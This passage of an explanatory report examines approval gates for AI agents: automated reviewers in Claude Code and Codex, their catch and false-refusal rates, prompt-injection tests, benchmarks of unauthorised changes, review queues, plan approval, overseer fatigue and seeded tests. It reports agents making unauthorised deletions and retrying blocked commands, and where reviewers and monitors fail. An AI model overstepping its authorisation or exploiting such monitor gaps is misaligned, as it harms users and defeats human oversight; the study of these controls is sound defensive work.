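A careful expert on a high-stakes change might well come closer to 60%. The reviewer's most common error in March was misreading the user's consent, whereas the user knows what they meant. A database administrator also knows which copy is live, a fact that may be missing from the text the reviewer reads. Such a person would see a few requests a week rather than fifty in a session. But people may read a request less carefully if they know that software has already approved it. The study didn't test such people, so it can't settle the question.

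The cost formula shows how good the second reviewer has to be. If an action could lose $50,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, an automated reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions leaves an expected loss of $8.50. A human review costs about 90 cents, including the cost of false refusals, so it pays if the person catches more than about 11% of the harmful actions the automated reviewer missed. The testers would catch less than that, but an attentive expert should easily catch more.

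### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap remained at every level of severity.

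These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, so the two modes were equally safe. If the systems flagged 159 manual-approval sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all ten harmful ones in each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

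Users also chose their own mode at that time, so the two groups may have done different work. The grader was a model, like the reviewer, so it may have missed the same kinds of harm. However, people probably use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to cause damage, and this could bias the comparison against auto mode. The comparison is encouraging because it comes from real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

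### Ambiguous requests

An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced a much worse result. In April, they tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. For each request, they decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to change, and placed similar, unauthorised items beside them. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them were unauthorised.

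| | Unauthorised changes missed | Authorised changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 changes | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The other 93 changes were of a kind that auto mode allows without review. Of the changes it did check, the reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it did not distinguish between them on these tasks. The agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, which inflates the 32% figure, but the reviewer still let through 70% of the unauthorised changes it checked.

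Ji and colleagues point out that the 70.3% and Anthropic's 17% don't contradict each other. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately makes the right and wrong targets look alike. The reviewer often needs to know the state of the system to tell them apart, but the harness removes the tool results that describe it. The benchmark uses invented tasks and a single agent model, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April. Nobody knows how much everyday work resembles these requests, though "clean up my old branches" is an ordinary thing to ask an agent to do.

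Higher stakes made the reviewer refuse more often without making it much more accurate. On requests involving live or shared systems, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false refusals rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest that for risky actions the software could ask the user to confirm instead of refusing. A person would then decide the cases where the reviewer detects the risk but can't determine what the user wanted.

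### Judging effects instead of text

A reviewer may also learn little about a command's effects from its text. A routine command to tidy a project can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on the project's scripts. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026), which runs each command in an isolated environment with no network connection. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and where it tried to connect. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the previous state.

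The researchers compared Caper with auto mode on 682 tasks in which an agent could cause harm, and on 102 tasks in which the harmful action was inside a program that the agent's command ran. The table shows how many tasks ended in harm.

| | Risky tasks | Harm inside a program |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

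Auto mode reduced harm only slightly. But the researchers ran its reviewer on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the figures are better evidence about the design than about the product that Anthropic's customers use. Caper used the same two models, so the last two rows can be compared fairly.

A stricter reviewer could not have matched this result. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave each of the 102 tasks a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. When their reviewing model read only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it also had the report of effects, it blocked 1.0%. The method suits file changes, which software can undo. Software can't try out an email or a bank transfer this way, so the gate still has to hold those actions before they happen.

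### Fixed limits and hidden judgements

Willison (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when the mode first appeared. He doubts that a model can reliably protect against prompt injection, because its decisions are not fully predictable. He would rather run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment where fixed rules limit which files and network addresses they can reach. After Anthropic published its August results, Willison still wanted to find a productive way to keep agents from having dangerous access in the first place.

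People aren't predictable either, and those in the tester study did far worse than the model. But different people make different mistakes, whereas an attacker who finds text that misleads a widely used automated reviewer may be able to use it against everyone who relies on that reviewer.

Anthropic's August evidence on attacks only partly answers this. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without a reviewer. The models themselves resisted almost every attempt, so the test left the reviewer very little to stop. A trial by the safety company Apollo Research is more informative about the reviewer, which missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

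A sandbox, by contrast, applies its limits reliably but can't account for what the user wants, so an agent allowed to edit a project can also ruin it. The two methods therefore work better together, with the sandbox limiting the damage and the reviewer deciding on exceptions.

Michael and Roesner complain that automated reviewers give users little insight into how they decide. They believe that one silently approved the email draft that the Claude chatbot created despite the "Needs approval" setting. Claude Code is more open, since users can print the reviewer's full list of rules and add their own. But users can't tell from a rule how a model will apply it. For example, a user who read that auto mode blocks deletions of other people's work could not have predicted the AmPermBench results.

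### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs agents in a sandbox and uses an automated reviewer only for actions that would go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have prompted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

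The reviewer also gets more information than the one in auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that it reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up. This could help with questions such as who owns a job. It also exposes the reviewer to persuasion by the agent and to planted text, risks Anthropic chose to avoid. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same tasks with the same model, so it is hard to say which is better.

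Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals may have been correct, since users approve harmful requests too. In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.0% of attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded when it had full access, and 5.8% succeeded when it used Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

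Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file in a folder the agent may edit. Trębacz and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Like auto mode, Auto-review stops the agent after three refusals in a row. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again. This ties the user's answer to a specific action much more tightly than a remark in conversation does.

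### Predicting what the user would choose

Auto mode and Auto-review mainly judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues instead tried to predict each user's choices. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations, such as booking a flight. They then combined a language model that learned from each person's earlier answers with a method that used similar people's answers.

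The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any of the person's earlier answers, it got 66.9% right, and answers from one to four earlier tasks improved this considerably. When it made only the predictions it was confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%. A gate could therefore ask the user only about the cases where the system is unsure.

Learning from people's choices suits questions with no single right answer. People differ on whether a travel site should have their phone number, for example, and no general rule about harm can settle that. But the method can only be as good as the choices it learns from, and Wu, Yang and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little. The limitation is severe for dangerous commands, because a system that perfectly predicted the answers of Anthropic's testers would have approved 86% of those commands.

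## Can approval keep up with agents that run for hours or in large numbers?

Even with an automated reviewer, some requests go to a person, who can answer only a limited number. Suppose ten agents each make 60 consequential tool calls an hour, and a careful review takes 33 seconds, about the median for the consequence screen in the 80-person experiment. One person would need 5.5 hours to review each hour's 600 calls. If the harness sent only 5% of them to a person, the reviews would take 16.5 minutes.

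The 5% is an assumption, and the real share may be higher. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes a prototype at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. A small model approved the 90% of an agent's actions that were routine and sent the other 10%, which were sensitive, to a person. At that rate, ten agents would need 33 minutes of review an hour.

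If the harness sent every call to one approver, the backlog would eventually stop growing, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. The approver could answer at most 109 requests an hour. This would reduce the ten agents' combined output from 600 calls an hour to 109, about as many as two agents would make without waiting.

### How long requests wait

Requests arrive unevenly, so some have to wait even when the approver has enough time for all of them. A standard model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around an average of s, and that one person answers in order of arrival. If reviews fill a share ρ of the approver's time, the average wait before a review starts is

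> wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The table applies this to reviews that take 33 seconds on average.

| Requests per hour | Share of the approver's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27.5% | 13 seconds |
| 55 | 50% | 34 seconds |
| 87 | 80% | 2.2 minutes |
| 98 | 90% | 4.9 minutes |
| 104 | 95% | 11 minutes |
| 108 | 99% | 54 minutes |

When requests increase by a fifth, from 87 to 104 an hour, the wait becomes five times as long. Most approvers also have other work. If someone can spare only a third of their attention, so that each review takes 99 seconds, 30 requests an hour take up 82.5% of their time, and each request waits almost eight minutes on average.

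A long queue also pressures the approver to be careless. At 104 requests an hour, an approver who spends half as long on each request cuts the average wait from 11 minutes to 15 seconds. The agents' users would notice the shorter wait immediately but might not notice the harmful requests the approver missed.

Requests are delayed more by an approver's hours off duty than by busy periods. If an approver works 8 hours in 24 and answers instantly while working, a request that arrives at a random moment waits 5 hours and 20 minutes on average. A second approver in another time zone, covering the next eight hours, would reduce the average to 1 hour and 20 minutes.

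An agent that makes 60 calls an hour and needs a person's approval for 5% of them makes a request every 20 minutes on average. If it stops at the first request, it will typically work for about 20 minutes of a 16-hour night. For an even chance of running until morning without stopping, it could need approval for only about one call in 1,400. Agents can therefore run unattended for long periods only if they ask much less often or continue without an answer.

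### Approving a plan

One way to reduce the number of approval requests is to have the user approve a plan before the agent starts. Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI works this way (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The agent proposes a list of steps in ordinary language, and the user can edit it, ask for changes or accept it. The agent starts only after the user accepts.

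Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts can prevent a long run in the wrong direction. If an agent asked for a laptop charger plans to search Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one can correct the plan in a few seconds. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code's users refuse them far more often than single actions.

Approving a plan doesn't bind the agent to exact actions. A step such as "create a CSV file from the paper metadata" doesn't specify what the file will contain or where the agent will save it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Magentic-UI asks for approval again when it makes a new plan, but a model decides when a new plan is necessary. If the agent departs from the plan without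 detecting it, the user gets no new request.

Magentic-UI therefore also checks individual actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The software asks the user before taking an always irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and takes never irreversible ones, such as scrolling, without asking. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a separate model decides whether to ask. A harness could also turn parts of the plan into fixed limits. For example, if the user approves a plan to pay three named suppliers, the harness could refuse a payment to a fourth.

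### Checking part of the way through

Even when the plan is right, an agent can make a mistake at step three of sixteen. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when to bring the user back. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

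When the final result was wrong, participants usually read the agent's log from the beginning, found the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The log could be misleading. In one case it recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

Checking more often costs time, but it also reduces how much work an error spoils. In a simplified version of the problem, the user checks every n steps, each check takes c seconds, each step goes wrong with probability e, and redoing a step takes r seconds. An error spoils about half the steps since the last check, so the average time lost per step is roughly

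> c/n + e × r × n/2

The user spends the least time on checking and redoing work by checking every n = √(2c / (e × r)) steps, where c is the time a check takes, r is the time it takes to redo a step, and e is the chance that a step goes wrong. If a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds and one step in ten goes wrong, the user should check about every three steps. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, the best interval is about 32 steps. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors therefore needs a tenth as many checks.

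Zhou and colleagues' model is more detailed. It gives each step its own error rate and cost, includes the time needed to find an error, and works backwards from the last step to choose the checkpoints. They tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps.

With the model's checkpoints, a task took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people only had to think about the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

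Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people would save less time with a more reliable agent. The model also accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, as it can with a shopping basket but not with an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

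### Batches

A gate can also hold requests and present them together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch as a diff. The approver can then judge related actions together and may notice a cumulative violation that no single request shows. The approver also doesn't have to switch tasks thirty times an hour.

Batching adds delay. If the gate sends a batch every hour, a request waits half an hour on average before anyone can see it. Batching also doesn't shorten the reading much if the requests are unrelated, since thirty careful reviews still take 16.5 minutes. An "approve all" button makes it easy to approve requests without reading them. The approver should be able to refuse one item and accept the rest, and the approval should be bound to the exact list on the screen.

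The study by Zhou and colleagues supports keeping batches small. Participants who saw the whole history only at the end found it disorienting, and one said they didn't know which step to check. A batch of twelve edits to one document is probably easier for people to review than a day of unrelated requests.

### Grants with a limit

Bounded grants, like those in Agent Step-Up, also reduce the number of requests. For example, the online shop could let its agents make refunds of up to $200 each, and $2,000 a day in total, without asking.

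Many products offer looser grants, such as "always allow" answers and session-wide permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that these only widen what an agent may do, and that no production system they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. An expiry date helps, but a fast agent can still make many calls before the grant expires. If each agent makes 60 calls an hour, an eight-hour grant covers 480 calls by one agent and 4,800 by ten.

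A shared budget limits the total loss however fast the agents work. If each of the ten agents has its own $2,000 allowance instead, the shop could lose $20,000 in a day. Even a shared $2,000 budget could cost the shop $60,000 over 30 days if it renews automatically each day and nobody looks at the refunds. Budgets work much better for money than for information, because a single email could disclose the whole customer list.

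### Staging work for one final approval

Staging, which YoloFS uses for file changes, can also cover a whole task, so that the agent asks for approval only once, when it is ready to apply the result. In one of Vorwerck's examples, a Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 pm, and by 5 am it had finished and left three proposed code changes. Auto mode decided which of the agent's actions to allow during the night, so the engineer had no requests to answer.

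Staging postpones the review, which can be long. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so most of them presumably don't read it all.

Reviewers then have to rely on a smaller set of evidence. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes checking as moving from the person to evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a result. This saves time, but an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who assumed code was correct because it passed its tests. The evidence is stronger when a person wrote the tests, the agent can't edit them and the harness runs them.

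Some work can only be partly staged. An agent can leave emails as drafts overnight, but it can't act on replies until those emails are sent.

### Acting first and allowing an undo

An agent can carry out a reversible action immediately and leave a period in which someone can undo it. The approver then needs to answer only requests for irreversible actions, which may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

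If the same share applied to the ten agents, the approver would get about five requests an hour and spend less than three minutes on them. This is probably too optimistic, because the 600 calls in the example are all consequential, whereas the study's sample covered every kind of tool call. The study also used a model to judge each call in isolation, so the judgments could not always account for whether a backup existed or a person would review the result later.

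An undo period works only if somebody reviews the agent's actions before it ends. An approver who leaves at 5 pm on Friday and returns at 9 am on Monday is away for 64 hours, so a 24-hour undo period would give little protection over a weekend. The approver also needs something to prompt a review, such as a summary of what the agent did.

Other people may act on a mistake before anyone reverses it. If an agent sets the wrong price for a sofa, the shop can restore the old price in seconds, but it may already have 300 orders at the wrong one. The undo period should therefore be long enough for someone to notice the mistake, and the agent should not rely on it for changes that others will quickly act on.

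### Doing other work while waiting

The harness can also hold one action, tell the agent that approval is pending and let it continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In Magentic-UI, users can run several tasks at once, so a request in one doesn't delay the others, and a marker shows which tasks need input.

The approver may return in the morning to a large backlog. If ten agents each made three requests an hour and kept working through a 16-hour night, they would leave 480 requests, or 4.4 hours of review. Agents that stopped at their first request would leave only ten. As a compromise, a cap of three open requests per agent would limit the backlog to 30 requests, or 16.5 minutes of review.

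Requests also go out of date. If someone changes an order overnight, the agent has to propose its refund again in the morning. If the agent has meanwhile done other work that assumes the manager will approve, a refusal would waste that work.

Mozannar and colleagues think the main limit on running many agents in parallel is people's ability to oversee and manage them. Few people seem to run many at once. In 30 days of Claude Code data, Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users ran one or two agents at a time and only 4.7% ran four or more. Those who ran several spent most of their time with one of them. The data did not show whether agents had started other agents, so the number of agents per person may be higher.

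### How people supervise long runs today

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In early 2026 the median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Overnight runs were therefore very rare in interactive use at the time.

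The study also found that as users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Users with 750 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's stretches of work that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

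The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it may seem. A user who has turned prompts off can no longer refuse a step at a prompt, so some interruptions replace refusals. If experienced users also give the agent longer tasks, each stretch of work contains more actions that might lead to an interruption, and the number of interruptions per action may not have risen at all.

The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users were mostly directing the work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger was not among the top five reasons, though "excessive" may include some cases of overreach.

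Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic could not see whether people reviewed the results later, so the real figures may be higher.

In August 2026 Vorwerck reported that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. This figure doesn't measure whether the agent did the right thing in between, and turning off every check would probably increase it further. Evidence on safety has to come from catch rates and from harm in real sessions.

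The customers in Vorwerck's article still require approval for some actions. The Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto manually checks every call when an agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't a representative sample. But they kept manual approval where a mistake would reach other people or could do the most damage, which fits the case for requiring approval only for consequential actions.

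By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

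Approvals may account for only a small part of that waiting. An agent that has finished its task and needs a new one is also waiting for a person. In Anthropic's earlier study, 11% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. That count left out the harness's own permission prompts, but removing every approval would still leave people with many questions to answer.

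Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. It often isn't important when an agent is waiting for approval. A paused agent uses almost no computing power, so an overnight wait may be well worth it for a decision that could cost $50,000. Delay matters more when a customer is waiting or other people's work depends on the result.

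### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Sending fewer requests would reduce approval fatigue, but approvers might still lose the knowledge they need. Mitchell and colleagues, building on Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, which leaves the operator less prepared for the rare failure that requires a person to step in.

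Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use agents lose both skill and awareness of the current situation. A developer who no longer writes the code becomes less familiar with it and finds even simple faults harder to spot. Someone who learns a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill. The problem can also affect the agents themselves. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers train models on those approvals, training will reward such summaries.

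The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. The paper is a position paper with no new measurements of approvers, and some of the research it cites is about other activities. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Testing the claim about approvals would require researchers to follow approvers for months and compare the share of problems they catch with the share caught by similar people who had kept doing the work themselves.

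Some evidence suggests the concern is realistic. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, some employees worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. One said that when producing output is so easy, it gets harder "to actually take the time to learn something." Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so any loss of skill would have plenty of time to develop.

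Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions while following a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing.

Another reply is that fewer, larger decisions suit people better. Someone who makes three decisions a day has time to read the background, ask questions and consult a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, as they recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, however, most people preferred several small checks to one large one.

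The remaining disagreement is about whether people who make only the large decisions will still know enough to make them well. Suppose a database administrator approves one major change a week but hasn't written one in two years. The administrator may no longer notice that the agent has left out a step, even when rested and with plenty of time. More prompts would not help much, because approving routine commands gives little practice in designing a database change.

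Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest breaks, shifts for long-running tasks and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. They don't say how much practice is enough. Four hours every two weeks would take 5% of a full-time schedule. That is reasonable for the few people who approve an organisation's most consequential actions, but harder to justify for everyone who uses an agent.

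## How can an organisation tell whether its approvals are real checks?

Suppose the online shop's log shows that finance managers approved 1,164 of 1,200 large refunds last year, each with a valid signature. The log proves that someone with the right key answered each request, but it would look the same whether the managers had examined every order or approved refunds without checking. A year without a known loss proves little either, because there may have been no bad refunds to catch, or some may not have been discovered yet.

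### Signs in the log

An approval gate can record more than the approver's answers. The extra records can show that an approval involved no check, but they are much less useful for confirming that a check took place.

Time to decision is the easiest measure to collect. A manager who approves a 200-word request after two seconds can't have read it. But a manager who takes ten minutes may have spent nine of them on the phone, and one who decides quickly may have already discussed the sofa with the customer. Once managers know the company tracks the time, they can also leave a request open for a while before approving it.

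The gate can also record whether the approver opened the details. Someone who never opened report.csv can't have noticed the raw invoice rows in it. But an approver can open a file without reading it. Few clicks may also be a sign of good design, because a good approval screen shows the important facts without a click.

Like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, the refusal rate is a poor guide because nearly all the refused requests may be harmless. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the related point that counting how often officials override an algorithm doesn't show whether they overrode the right cases. Setting a target for refusals would make the rate even less useful, because a manager who has to refuse 5% of refunds can refuse some harmless ones.

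High agreement between two approvers is weak evidence that they are checking requests. Two managers who each approved a random 97% of requests would agree on about 94% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). They would agree even more often if the second manager saw the first one's answer and followed it.

An organisation can estimate how many harmful requests its approvers miss by comparing two people's correct refusals. Suppose two managers review the same requests. One catches 20 harmful requests, the other catches 15, and 10 of these are the same, so the second manager caught half of what the first one caught. If the second also caught half of all the harmful requests, there were about 30, and both managers missed about five of them.

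However, this estimate is too optimistic when both people catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the automated reviewer blocked 937, the human testers refused 143, and 137 were in both groups. The same calculation gives a total of 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 commands, which would mean both missed 35. The actual total was 1,053, and both missed 110.

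### Planting requests with a known answer

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by having the gate mix seeded test requests, which look harmful but are harmless, in with the real ones. The shop's gate could copy a genuine refund request, replace the customer's card with an unrelated account, and send the copy to a manager through the usual channel. She catches the test if she refuses the request, and no money moves if she misses it and approves.

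Testing managers with fraudulent refund requests takes some care when approvals carry signatures, because a manager who approves a test would produce a valid signature for it on their phone. The gate can make the executor reject that signature by giving the test a single-use number that the executor already treats as used. The shop also needs to measure how often each manager refuses legitimate refunds, since a manager who refused everything would catch every test.

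Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked much the same way, but each person saw only one dangerous command. Nobody seems to have published a trial that mixes test requests with the real agent requests people answer at work.

A small number of tests gives only a rough figure. If approvers catch a share p of n tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate, called the Wilson interval, is

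> (p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

| Tests caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt about an approver's miss rate. An approver who misses 10% of harmful requests has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 tests in a row, so 30 out of 30 only just rules out a 10% miss rate at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n catches without a miss put the miss rate below about 3/n with the same confidence, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss.

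The approvers who make the most important decisions are the hardest to measure because they get few requests. If a manager gets two requests a week and the gate adds one test for every ten, 50 tests will take almost five years. Pooling ten managers would cut this to about six months, but the result would describe the group and could hide one manager who approves everything. The shop could instead run a special session with many tests, but people who know they are looking for threats do much better than people doing their normal work.

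The interval also applies only to the kinds of harm tested. A test using fifty refunds to the wrong account doesn't measure whether managers would notice a refund that looks fine on its own but is the fourth for the same order.

### How airports do it

Airports already do this kind of testing. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security screener finds it. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

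At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. This probably overstates how many real threats they would find, because some of the projected threats looked unrealistic and should be easier to find than real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

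Screeners rated 65% of the images unrealistic when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags. Among the bags, images with threats that were harder to recognise tended to look more realistic. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that those who find more projected threats also do better in a certification test.

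A company could easily make the same mistakes with an approval gate. If a test refund were for an order that doesn't exist, anyone who looked up the order would realise it was a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may learn to look for flaws in the projected images instead of for threats, and approvers could also learn what tests look like. Copying a genuine request and changing one detail should make this harder. The company could also show approvers old tests and ask how realistic they were, as the researchers did.

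Using only the most realistic kind of test would be a mistake, though. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend that airports keep projecting some threats onto loose items, because screeners might otherwise pay less attention to trays. If the shop tested only refunds above $5,000, its managers might learn to check smaller ones less carefully.

### What frequent tests do to approvers

Tests may make approvers more careful as well as measure how careful they are. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, and tests make suspicious requests more common. Riz à Porta and colleagues call this the most important use of threat image projection, and say the feedback may also motivate screeners. But their study measured how realistic the images were, so it doesn't show how much the tests improve detection.

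Suppose one real request in 1,000 is harmful, and the gate adds 20 suspicious test requests for every 1,000 real ones. An approver then sees 21 suspicious requests instead of one. If this makes the approver more alert, the measured catch rate will hold only while the tests continue.

It also means that about 95% of suspicious requests are tests. Approvers might start refusing these requests without reporting them, so a real attack could be refused but never investigated. The gate should therefore show right after each decision whether the request was a test. This also keeps approvers from wrongly concluding that the agent tried to steal money.

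There is little evidence about how tests affect approvers' trust in their employer. Approvers might well resent tests that they see as traps, especially if one miss could count against them. Such a policy would also be unfair because small samples are unreliable. An approver who catches 85% of tests on average has an 18% chance of catching seven or fewer out of ten. A company can announce that it runs tests without saying when, and treat poor results first as a reason to change the approval screen or cut the number of requests. If most approvers miss the same test, the screen is a more likely cause than carelessness.

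### What EU law requires

EU airport rules involve a minimum hit rate, but the EU's AI Act sets no such minimum for people who oversee AI. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that refunds sofas or edits code usually would not count as high-risk.

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. People can be aware of this tendency and still not resist it. Similarly, developers who had heard of problems with agents were no more careful about approvals.

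Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products, such as medical devices. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

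EU data protection law has a test for token approvals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and are based solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the official guidelines, which state that an organisation cannot avoid this rule "by fabricating human involvement". Human oversight must be meaningful, and the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

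Suppose an agent proposes to reject loan applications and an employee approves every rejection by reflex. The law may then treat the rejections as fully automated, even if the employee signed each one. Seeded tests would give the bank better evidence than signatures, because they can show whether the employee ever changes a wrong result.

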